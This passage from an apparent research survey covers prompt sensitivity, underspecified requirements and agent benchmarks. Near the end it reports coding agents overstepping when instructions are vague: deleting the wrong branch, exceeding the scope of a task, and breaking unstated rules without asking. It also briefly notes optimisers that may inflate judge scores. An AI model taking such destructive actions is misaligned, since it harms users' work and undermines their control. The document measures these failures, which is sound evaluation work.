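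Neither fix makes individual answers stable. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The graders gave the same verdict under every template for only 73% of the questions, and for 52% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. About a quarter of the questions therefore had mixed results, which rigid grading can't explain because people graded the answers. The researchers nevertheless cite the 73% figure as evidence that templates matter little.

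Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern in July 2026 when they paraphrased the questions themselves. They tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and several sizes of Qwen3, using grading designed to treat all paraphrases alike. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points. But for up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the most common verdict across all wordings.

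Random variation between runs could account for some of these changes. To check, Faghih and colleagues, in their October paper, had four models answer about 400 questions in seven wordings each, five times per wording, at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen3-8B on the factual benchmark TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. Faulty paraphrases are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because even if 3% of paraphrases changed the meaning, only about 6% of pairs would include one that did.

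The remaining effect is probably largest where the model is unsure. Zhuo and colleagues found that models were more robust to rewording when they gave the correct answer a higher probability. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked inside small models. To a first approximation, the change in the log probability of a token $y$ between two prompts has an upper limit:

$$|\Delta \log p(y)| \le \lVert\nabla_h \log p(y)\rVert \cdot \lVert\Delta h\rVert$$

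Here $\Delta h$ is the difference between the model's internal representations of the two prompts, and the gradient measures how strongly the output responds to it. In the models tested, the representations of equivalent prompts moved further apart from layer to layer. The limit correlated strongly with PSS, and forcing the difference to zero at one layer reduced the sensitivity. This suggests that PSS reflects how the models process prompts as well as how their answers are graded, at least in models of up to four billion parameters.

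### Rewording requests to agents

Frontier models can be very consistent on simple questions. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) posed 20 short factual questions in three ways, for example neutrally, with a promised reward and with a threatened punishment. It reports that the frontier models did extremely well.

For models that call tools, other disturbances can matter more than wording. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, most of them small, in *AgentRobustBench*. Typos and paraphrases reduced accuracy by less than 5%, while misleading tool descriptions reduced it by about 40% and runtime errors by about 30%. An earlier study that they cite found losses of 13–19% when requests or toolkits changed, but many of those errors were mismatched parameter values, so scoring may explain some of the losses. For example, an agent that enters "NYC" when the answer key has "New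 York" may be marked wrong even if it would book the right flight.

Rigid matching can also cause real failures, not just grading errors, when it is part of the agent's own software. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested a scaffold with a gate that matched incoming requests to the steps of a task and blocked repeated or premature ones. When a second model rephrased the requests, the gate sometimes reported that an outstanding step was already done, so the agent skipped it. The rephrasings made no difference to the versions that gave the agent plain text.

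*Read and Ignore* (2026) also supports the explanation based on missing instructions. It placed small models in public-service settings without a definite task. In the education scenario, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, 0% under one rewording and 100% under another. The rewordings were not all strictly equivalent, though, because "It is entirely up to you what you do" invites action in a way that "No task has been assigned to you" doesn't.

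These experiments provide little evidence about long tasks. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that an agent that misreads an instruction can carry the mistake into its later actions, but that most robustness studies of agents have varied the system around the agent instead of the user's words. Summary scores can also miss the effect of rewording. For example, the prompt robustness ratio of Rabanser and colleagues divides overall accuracy on reworded tasks by overall accuracy on the originals, so it cannot show which tasks had different results.

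### When models tie on average

Two models with the same average accessibility may suit different uses. For a question with accessibility $a$, the chance of at least one success in two wordings plus the chance of two successes is

$$1-(1-a)^2+a^2 = 2a$$

If two models have equal averages, the one with the higher Access@2 must have the lower Reliable@2. With five wordings the trade-off is no longer exact, but Faghih and colleagues often found it. In 53% of the 118 pairs of models whose averages were within two points of each other, the model with the higher Access@5 had the lower Reliable@5. On a tool-calling benchmark, GPT-5.4-mini scored 9.6 points higher than the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B on Reliable@5 but 6.8 points lower on Access@5.

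The profile can also show how a change affects a model. When the researchers turned on the thinking mode of six Qwen3 models, average accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 3.0 points, but the share of questions that the models answered correctly under every wording fell by 10.9 points.

Using five different wordings instead of repeating one wording five times lowered pass^5, the chance that all five attempts succeed, by 0.5 to 11.3 points. An airline that tests its agent by repeating one standard refund request will therefore probably overestimate how reliably the agent serves customers who phrase the request in their own ways. Testing two wordings of half the questions uses no more prompts than one ordinary run. On all but the smallest of the six benchmarks, this method estimated average accessibility about as precisely as an ordinary run estimates accuracy.

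A model can also give consistent answers because it relies too little on the rest of its input. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested models with reworded questions about chest X-rays. MedGemma-27B changed its answer on 9.4% of questions about whether a finding was present, compared with 18.2% for the smaller MedGemma-4B. But when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image, the larger model still gave the same answer 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the smaller one. The larger model was apparently more consistent partly because it relied less on the X-ray.

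### Judge models depend on wording too

Judge models, which Hua and colleagues used to replace rigid scoring, also have prompts. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judge models their original instructions and four paraphrases. One version asked whether a response was "understandable", another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 across five runs with unchanged instructions. With reworded instructions, it averaged 0.40 across the main results, although the paper's text also gives a figure of 0.24. People who used the reworded instructions reached 0.80.

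Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was higher for judging whether evidence supported an answer (0.69) than for rating open-ended responses from 1 to 10 (0.28). Part of that difference may come from the metric, which treats a 7 and an 8 as a complete disagreement. But rewording the judge's instructions also changed rankings. When judges marked answers to reading-comprehension questions, GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third among four models, though on one dialogue test the ranking never changed.

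Hua and colleagues' main finding holds despite this problem. They used the same judging instructions for all templates, a second judge model gave nearly the same accuracies on ARC-Challenge, and human graders largely agreed with the judge.

Subasic and colleagues suggest combining several wordings and accepting a verdict only if more than half of them agree. On three datasets, these verdicts correlated with human scores at 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.54 or 0.55 for a plain average. However, on tasks with more than two possible scores, the five wordings reached a majority in only 59% of cases, so the rule can look better by leaving out difficult ones. When the researchers used the average for cases without a majority, the advantage disappeared on two of the three datasets. They also did not compare their method with repeating one wording five times, so repetition alone may explain part of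 the gain.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combined repeated runs with close variants of each question. The November 2026 benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. The tasks are easy for most people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The variants keep the task but may rename things, reorder clauses or change details of an image, and the correct answer can change too, so they are not strict paraphrases.

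The researchers ran each prompt six times and estimated the probability that a model would get all four prompts in a family right in four runs each, which requires 16 successes. The top five models succeeded on 96–98% of single runs but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. Results for five of the 18 models follow.

| Model | One run | All four runs of one prompt | All 16 runs of a family |
|---|---|---|---|
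| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

Much of the fall in the last column comes from requiring a model to pass all four prompts in a family. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four prompts were independent, its family score would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, which is close to the measured 80.5%. A model that failed one prompt was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others in the family, so most failures don't indicate that it lacks the skill altogether. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half from prompts it failed in only some runs.

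The scores are also lower than they would be on a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in a panel had failed it at least once. Most of the models in the panel were older than those in the table. People who tried the original version of each question got 90.8% right, a lower score than the best models got on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects.

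## Requirements that the prompt leaves out

Unlike rewording a prompt, omitting an important requirement leaves part of the request undecided. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this underspecification in *What Prompts Don't Say*. In their example, a developer building a trip adviser tells the model to be friendly, make no bookings and clarify ambiguous preferences, but doesn't mention visas or the weather. When a user asks about a week in China in July, the model may or may not warn about entry requirements, and either response follows the prompt.

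*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes underspecification from ambiguity. A careful reader can find the competing readings of an ambiguous request in its text, but the text of an underspecified request doesn't show what is missing. A model can fill the gap with an assumed value without indicating that it has done so. Studies of coding often group the two together.

To measure the effect of leaving a requirement out of a prompt, an evaluator first has to decide what a good response should contain, and the results depend on that decision.

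### Checking requirements one at a time

Yang and colleagues chose three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. They collected possible requirements from prompts that developers had published, possible failures that GPT-4o listed, and GPT-4o's critiques of responses by three small models. Three annotators per task then picked the requirements they considered important. The researchers kept 20 for each task, each picked by at least one annotator.

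They wrote 20 prompts per task, each stating ten of the 20 requirements. Every requirement appeared in ten prompts and was absent from the other ten, so the researchers could compare the same requirement stated and unstated in prompts of similar length. Each prompt ran on 100 test inputs. The satisfaction rate of requirement $r$ under prompt $P$ is

$$S_r(P) = \frac{\text{number of responses under } P \text{ that meet } r}{100}$$

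The effect of omitting $r$ is the difference between the average of $S_r$ over the prompts that state $r$ and its average over those that omit it. The standard deviation of $S_r$ within each group shows how much the result depends on the rest of the prompt.

A short program checked simple requirements such as a minimum length, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the others by following a written plan. A person reviewed 1,095 of these judgments and agreed with 95.6% of them. A conditional requirement counts as met whenever it doesn't apply, which inflates the models' scores. For example, advice about a domestic trip automatically passes the visa check.

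### How often models meet unstated requirements

The main experiment used GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, which have all since been replaced by newer models. On average, the models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt didn't state it, and the largest drop was 93.1 points. Yet in 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its responses. This share varied widely between kinds of requirement.

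| Kind of requirement | Met almost always when unstated |
|---|---|
| About format | 70.7% |
| About content | 39.9% |
| About style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every input | 53.2% |
| Applies only to some inputs | 22.9% |
| From developers' prompts | 65.2% |
| From GPT-4o's ideas about failures | 40.0% |
| From critiques of small models' responses | 21.5% |

The last three rows show how much the 41.1% depends on where the requirements came from. The critiques listed things that small models had left out, so a low rate for those requirements partly reflects how they were chosen. When Yang and colleagues added two tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the share fell to 25.1%. The average effect of omitting a requirement changed less, at 24.1 points (83.6% when stated and 59.5% when not), so it is the better number to apply to other tasks. The judge model is also less accurate than the 98% cut-off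 requires, so the 41.1% is approximate even for the original three tasks.

How often unstated requirements were met also depended more on the rest of the prompt. Their satisfaction rates had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across prompts, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. Some of the variation in stated requirements came from conflicts between them. When conflicting requirements were excluded, the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points for stated requirements but stayed between 7 and 8 for unstated ones. So a developer who adds a sentence about budgets to a trip adviser's prompt may change how often it mentions visas.

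She will probably notice only by reading responses. Suppose that a requirement applies to a share $a$ of inputs, the model violates it in a share $b$ of those, and she notices a share $c$ of the violations. To find at least one violation with probability $C$, she has to read

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-abc)}$$

responses. If the visa requirement applies to 20% of requests, the model omits the warning half the time and she never overlooks an omission, she needs 29 responses for a 95% chance. If she overlooks half the omissions, she needs 59. She also has to repeat the exercise whenever the prompt or the model changes.

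### Regressions after a model update

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of updates by comparing three 2024 versions of GPT-4o, and separately three versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Most satisfaction rates stayed the same or improved, but 22.9% got worse. Rates fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. On the two added tasks, the shares were 4.3% for unstated requirements and 2.3% for stated ones. Between the May and August versions of GPT-4o, for instance, product descriptions became 48% less likely to be easy to skim.

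Chance explains little of this, because with 100 responses per version the standard error of a difference between two rates is at most about 7 percentage points. Sampling alone would produce a fall of more than 20 points in roughly one comparison in 400. A developer who tests only the requirements in her prompt will miss the ones most likely to regress.

### Why stating everything also fails

Writing every requirement into the prompt is an imperfect remedy because models meet requirements less reliably when given many at once. When Yang and colleagues stated requirements one at a time, the models met them 98.7% of the time. With 19 in one prompt, the average rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. If GPT-4o's failures on different requirements were independent, at most 5% of its responses would meet all 19 (0.85¹⁹).

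Some requirements conflict. Asking for an explanation that beginners can follow reduced the satisfaction of other requirements, such as describing the code's error handling, by up to 41 points. Satisfaction also fell for requirements with no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples fell by 81 points as the number of requirements grew from one to 19.

A better prompt might state only what the model would otherwise miss. Yang and colleagues tested two automatic methods on Llama-3.3-70B, starting from prompts with 19 requirements. The first, COPRO-R, repeatedly rewrites the prompt and keeps the version with the highest average satisfaction over all 20 requirements. The second searches for the best combination of requirements to include. COPRO-R gained 5.8 points. The second method gained 3.8 and also shortened the prompts by 41–45%. On travel advice, however, both gained less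 than a point.

Two general-purpose optimisers that didn't use the requirement checks gave small gains on two tasks and a slight loss on travel advice. The comparison partly reflects spending, because when the researchers gave one of them, COPRO, the same budget as COPRO-R on the code task, it came within 0.2 points of COPRO-R, though it took 2.8 times as long. COPRO-R and the switch method also optimised for the checks later used to score them, so part of their gain may come from raising the judge model's scores in ways that users wouldn't value.

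### Tests on 2026 models

Yang and colleagues found similar patterns with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Tests of newer models have measured omissions in other ways, and each uses a different method to identify what was missing.

In *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents plan trips for travellers whom the request describes in a few words, such as "with children". The benchmark's designers decided which facilities suit each of 13 traveller types and listed them in a table that the agent doesn't see. The scoring program checks whether the bookings include these facilities. GPT-5.6, the best of 15 models in July 2026, failed this check on 53.7% of the tasks where it applied. Its next-highest failure rate was 13.3%, for schedules that leave too little travel time. Qi and colleagues attribute every shortfall to the agents because a reference plan passes all the checks. That plan proves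 that the table can be satisfied, but not that a good travel agent would infer the same facilities from "with children", and a different table would give a different failure rate.

*EnigmaForge* (September 2026) gives the model a story without a question, so the model has to work out what the problem is and act on it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 80.1% of the time, and telling it the question made no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded only 22.0% of the time, although it was second best at recovering the facts of the story. A model's score on explicit questions can therefore be a poor guide to how it handles an unstated one.

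*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined what real users leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers used an agent that searches the literature and writes reports, and they often rewrote their question after seeing the first answer. In 176 cases the final question added information that the first had lacked. Of these, 45% added limits on scope, 37% technical terms and 33% preferences about the answer. Wen and colleagues removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and gave the incomplete questions to GPT-5.4 and two smaller research agents. The reports covered less of what the user needed when scored against the complete questions, especially if the scope or technical terms were missing. But the share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly. An evaluator who checks only whether the citations support the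 claims won't notice that a report answers a broader question than the user meant.

*TestJack* (2026) identifies ambiguous requirements from the behaviour of models rather than from a list. It counts a requirement as ambiguous if the prompt doesn't state it and most of the models that have passed the task skip it. By this definition, every coding benchmark tested with the simpler version of the method contained underspecified prompts. However, the number of such prompts depends on which models are used. If later models met the unstated requirement by default, the same prompt would no longer count as underspecified.

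### When every answer agrees

One way to detect missing information is to give the model the same prompt several times. If the prompt has two readings, the model might choose one in some runs and the other in the rest. For code, a tester can run all the resulting programs on the same inputs and group those that give the same outputs. More than one group suggests that the prompt was unclear.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this idea in July 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They used three sets of programming tasks and an altered version of each, with descriptions made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They measured disagreement as the chance that two of a model's programs for a task give different outputs on a random test input. On the altered versions, disagreement rose 2.79-fold on average, which they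 illustrate with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but on many tasks the programs still agreed. The following results are for GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten programs for each of the 378 tasks in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

| Task descriptions | All ten programs agreed | Agreed and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 50.3% | 23.0% |
| Incomplete | 56.1% | 32.3% |
| Contradictory | 57.1% | 49.7% |

With the original descriptions, the ten programs agreed on a wrong solution in 11.1% of tasks. With incomplete descriptions, when the programs agreed, they were wrong more often than right. Consistent answers can therefore still be guesses, and a system that asks a clarifying question only when its samples disagree will not ask one in these cases. The effect was much smaller on the other two benchmarks, whose descriptions include sample inputs and outputs that partly replace the missing text.

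A program counts as "wrong" here if it fails the benchmark's hidden tests, which reflect one author's reading of the task. For example, one original MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always returned the largest number, but the tests accept only the largest integer. Another author could have written tests that accept the model's answer. The rate of wrong agreement therefore depends on who wrote the tests, unlike the overall rate of agreement, which depends only on the inputs used to compare the programs.

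More samples help slowly. If $k$ answers all agree, then with 95% confidence the chance that the next one differs is at most $\varepsilon$, where

$$k = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The calculation is the same as for the developer who reads responses. Ten matching answers leave $\varepsilon$ at 26%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 300 answers per task, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for the MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even that would show only that the model keeps to one reading of the request, which could still have others.

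Comparing programs from different models reveals more of a prompt's gaps than comparing programs from one model. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Orchid, a benchmark of 1,304 coding tasks with deliberately ambiguous requirements. One task asks for a program to "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, the program could return 1, 2, 3 or drop both 2s and return 1, 3. According to figures quoted in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026), two programs from the same model gave different outputs on 28% of inputs, and two from different models did so on 57%. When Yang, Hu and colleagues asked models whether a requirement was ambiguous, the models flagged most of the ambiguous ones but also many clear ones, and they often failed to locate the ambiguity.

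### Asking the model what is missing

In Mitsui's own method, the model lists the open points before it writes any code. For each point, the model writes two programs that resolve it differently and finds an input on which they disagree. Suppose the task is to compute the volume of a sphere and doesn't mention negative radii. Both programs give the same result for a radius of 3.5, but for −2 one produces an error and the other returns −33.51. A person then chooses between the two results, and the choice becomes a test for later code.

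In October 2026, Mitsui tried this with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 on 40 tasks, each with one known gap. When the models listed the open points and gave an example input for each, one exposed the gap in 77.5% of tasks and the other in 90%. When they wrote and ran the contrasting programs, both figures rose to 92.5%. After Mitsui excluded inputs that the method couldn't use or that separated the programs for an unrelated reason, the figures fell to 85% and 90%. Ordinary tests were much less useful, since 42.7% of the 600 test suites that three models wrote for these tasks contained no test that could distinguish the two readings.

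The drawback of reviewing the requirements is that the reviews raise many points. In a separate trial on ten tasks, all 30 reviews named the known gap, but they listed a median of seven points each, and only 17.3% of the points concerned that gap. Some of the other points may also have been real gaps, since the benchmark tracks only one per task. A person would still have to decide which points matter.

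Models seldom raise such points unprompted. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could often identify an ambiguous question when asked whether it was ambiguous, but their ordinary answers rarely reflected this. Adding retrieved documents made them even less likely to indicate that they needed more information, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

### Signals inside the model

The computation behind an answer may contain evidence that the answer doesn't show. In classification experiments by Pecher and colleagues, small models assigned lower probabilities to the permitted labels under minimal prompts than under full instructions, and these probabilities correlated with accuracy at up to 0.76.

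In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to estimate from a model's hidden state at the end of a prompt whether the prompt contains enough information. A hidden state is a list of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. They scored the probe by the probability that it rates a random incomplete prompt as less complete than a random complete one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

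In six open-weight models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B, probes trained on one set of maths problems scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another. For questions about a passage of text, the scores were 0.77 to 0.90. One of the maths sets pairs each solvable problem with a nearly identical unsolvable one. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.24 on that set, so the probes must have relied on something other than vocabulary.

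The signal was less useful in conversations where the user supplied information over several turns. Probes trained on single prompts mostly failed there. New probes trained on conversations scored about 0.93, but a word-frequency classifier reached 0.91.

Eight of the paper's authors audited these conversations, so the audit wasn't independent. They gave 728 verdicts and repeatedly found that details listed as necessary only confirmed what a reader would have assumed anyway. The researchers removed such details from the lists and dropped 81 of the 504 conversations. The audit shows that even a label as simple as "not enough information" depends on someone's view of what a model may safely assume.

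Kamiński and colleagues then used the probe on single prompts to decide when a model should decline to answer. In the four models they tested, the share of correct behaviour (declining when information was missing and answering correctly otherwise) rose by 15 to 21 points. A one-line instruction to abstain when unsure raised it by another 5 to 9 points more than the probe did. The probe could usually rank prompts within one dataset, but a cut-off set on one dataset didn't work on others. With the probe, the two models that the researchers examined more closely declined 94–99% of the maths problems and none of the questions in one of the passage sets.

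## Agents given incomplete instructions: asking, guessing and overstepping

When instructions are incomplete, an agent that guesses may delete the wrong file before anyone sees the guess, whereas a chatbot that guesses wrong produces a poor answer that the user can read and reject.

To test how an agent handles incomplete instructions, evaluators usually start from a task with a known solution and an automatic check. They remove a detail from the instructions but leave the check unchanged. Then they run the agent with the full instructions, without the detail, and without the detail but with a simulated user, which is another language model that has the original instructions and answers questions. The drop in success without the detail shows how much it mattered. Evaluators can then judge how well the agent asked questions and used the answers by how much of that drop it recovers when the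 simulated user is available.

An agent given incomplete instructions can fail to notice the gap, notice it and guess, ask a question that doesn't help, or get a useful answer and ignore it. Wen and colleagues label each response of a research agent as asking a question, stating an assumption and proceeding, or showing no sign of having noticed the gap. Stating an assumption deserves its own label because the user can still read it and correct it.

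### Noticing the gap

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on vague versions of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o condensed each issue into a summary, dropping code snippets and error messages. A simulated user, also GPT-4o, answered the agent's questions using only the original issue, and said it didn't have the information if the answer wasn't there. When the prompt required the agent to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

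In a separate experiment, agents received either the full issue or the summary and could choose whether to ask questions. The researchers counted how often an agent asked about a complete issue (a false positive) and how often it failed to ask about an incomplete one (a false negative). They also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions.

| Model | Error | May ask if unclear | Should check that all is clear | Asking is critical |
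|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Asked needlessly | 8% | 10% | 3% |
| | Failed to ask | 44% | 42% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Asked needlessly | 0% | 24% | 36% |
| | Failed to ask | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Asked needlessly | 46% | 95% | 93% |
| | Failed to ask | 57% | 9% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Asked needlessly | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Failed to ask | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Measuring reliability requires both the rate at which a model fails to ask necessary questions and the rate at which it asks unnecessary ones, because accuracy alone can hide the difference. Qwen 3 Coder never asked and was correct on about half the issues, the same score as a model that always asks. Changing the prompt cut Sonnet 3.5's rate of missed questions from 81% to 9%, so a low rate of asking may reflect a tendency not to interrupt more than an inability to detect missing information.

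Real incomplete issues may be harder to recognise as incomplete, because they tend to contain more technical detail than GPT-4o's summaries. The experiment also counted only questions in the first three turns, but some gaps become visible later. In *HiL-Bench* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in a set of database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

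### Removing one detail at a time

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, control more precisely what is missing. A language model splits a task's instructions into separate details and labels each as part of the goal, a constraint, an input or the context. It then scores how critical the detail is and how easily an agent could guess it, using 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and ranks the details by

$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality}\times(1-\text{guessability})$$

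The required name of an output file is critical and impossible to guess, so its priority is 1. An agent might find the name of an input file by listing the folder, so its priority is 0.5. The software deletes one or two details and edits the remaining sentence so that it reads naturally.

The researchers then run agents on the shortened task several times. If every run fails, they call the gap outcome-critical. If some runs succeed but the end results differ, they call it divergent. If all runs reach the same correct result, they call it benign. They discard cases where the deletion created a different but complete task, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users".

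The final set has 285 shortened tasks from three benchmarks of office work, coding and tool use. The following results are for the 100 tool-use tasks, with success measured by pass@3.

| Model | Full instructions | Detail missing | Missing, can ask | Runs with a question | Points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
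| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

The last column is the gain in pass@3 divided by the total number of questions. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. Two scores are 100% because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that those models had already solved. Under pass@3, a single lucky guess in three attempts is also enough to pass, so the table overstates how dependably these agents cope with missing details.

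### Acting on the wrong target

A check of the final result can miss damage done along the way. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark built to detect such damage. It has 69 families of tasks in deploying and maintaining software (DevOps), such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, 2,208 in total. The versions vary in how clearly they state the intended action (four levels), how clearly they identify its target (four levels), and how much damage is possible (two levels). Within each family, the software environment and the correct action stay the same.

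After each run, a program compares the environment with its earlier state and records whether the agent performed the intended action ($I$), touched a wrong target ($W$) or exceeded the necessary scope ($O$). Over a set of runs $R$,

$$\text{safe success} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\mathbf{1}[I_r \wedge \neg W_r \wedge \neg O_r]$$

so a run counts only if the agent did the right thing and nothing else. A run oversteps if $W$ or $O$ is true.

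Suppose a user asks an agent to "delete the old login branch", but two of her branches fit that description, login-2024 and login-test. She means login-2024, and login-test holds unfinished work. Five runs might score as follows.

| What the agent does | Intended action | Wrong target | Excessive scope | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes login-2024 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Deletes both login branches, one at a time | yes | yes | no | no |
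| Deletes only login-test | no | yes | no | no |
| Deletes every branch at once | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Asks which branch she means | no | no | no | no |

A test that checks only whether login-2024 is gone passes three of the five runs, including one that completed the task but destroyed unfinished work by deleting both login branches. Safe success is 20%, but this measure gives no credit for asking a question, so an evaluator has to report questions separately.

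Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and scaffold, with no human approving the actions.

| Scaffold and model | Safe success | Overstepped | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |

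DeepSeek-v4 had the highest number of both safe successes and oversteps because it acted in 83% of runs. The paper's headline result is that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Over all runs, the range is 27–46%.

Safe success depended most on how clearly the target was identified. When agents acted, the rate of safe success fell from 67.9% with a uniquely named target to 8.6% with the vaguest reference. Vagueness about the intended action had a smaller effect, lowering the rate from 50.9% to 29.4%. The possible damage had almost no effect on whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5% of low-risk runs and 64.0% of high-risk ones.

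*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) also separates finishing a task from obeying its rules. It combined five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, with four scaffolds. With full instructions, the agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs, and finished it while obeying every rule in 76.5%. When the instructions left out a rule, the agents still finished the task in 77.5% of runs, but none of the 2,880 runs both finished the task and obeyed every rule. An agent could satisfy an unstated rule only by inferring it, asking about it or happening to avoid the forbidden action, so the zero partly reflects how the researchers chose the rules. Even so, measuring only completion would have missed these failures.

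### Which questions are worth asking

A question is useful only if the answer would help and the user can give it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both conditions. They hid different kinds of information from SWE-bench Verified issues and ran a coding agent on 700 of the altered issues. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. To estimate how much each kind of information mattered, they fitted a model that predicts success from the kinds present and calculated Shapley values, which average each input's contribution to the prediction over all combinations of inputs. Error messages and similar evidence of the failure had the largest average value (0.183), followed by details of how to make the fix (0.098). The expected behaviour ranked fifth of six (0.057). The confidence intervals overlapped, so the ranking is tentative.

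The researchers called a question answerable if the original issue contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Only 37% of GPT-5's questions met this standard. A user can share an error log or a version number, but probably can't describe the order in which internal components run.

They used these findings to train CLARITI, a model with eight billion parameters that writes questions for a separate coding agent. On 250 issues, the agent solved 22.4% without questions, 35.6% with questions from GPT-5 and 36.8% with questions from CLARITI, compared with 41.6% when it had the full issue. The agent solved only three more issues with CLARITI than with GPT-5, but CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per issue and GPT-5 asked 5.1, so the gain was in the user's time. A version of CLARITI trained without the reward for answerable questions asked 2.5 questions per issue and raised success only to 24.4%.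 The researchers suggest that unanswerable questions fill the agent's context with useless text.

Trinh and colleagues penalise both too many questions and too few. Precision is the share of questions that concern a known gap, recall is the share of gaps that the questions resolve, and

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

An agent that resolves four of five gaps but asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has a recall of 80%, a precision of 8% and an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. In the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex had the opposite problem, with a precision of 55.3% but a recall of 14.0%. One weakness of the measure is that any question outside the list of known gaps counts as wasted, even if it concerns a real gap that the annotators missed.

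Ask-F1 also ignores what a failure would cost. Pu and colleagues argue that an agent should ask when the expected value of the answer exceeds the cost of the interruption. If the answer raises the chance of success from $p_0$ to $p_1$, a failure costs $L$ and a question costs $c$, this means asking when

$$(p_1-p_0)\,L > c$$

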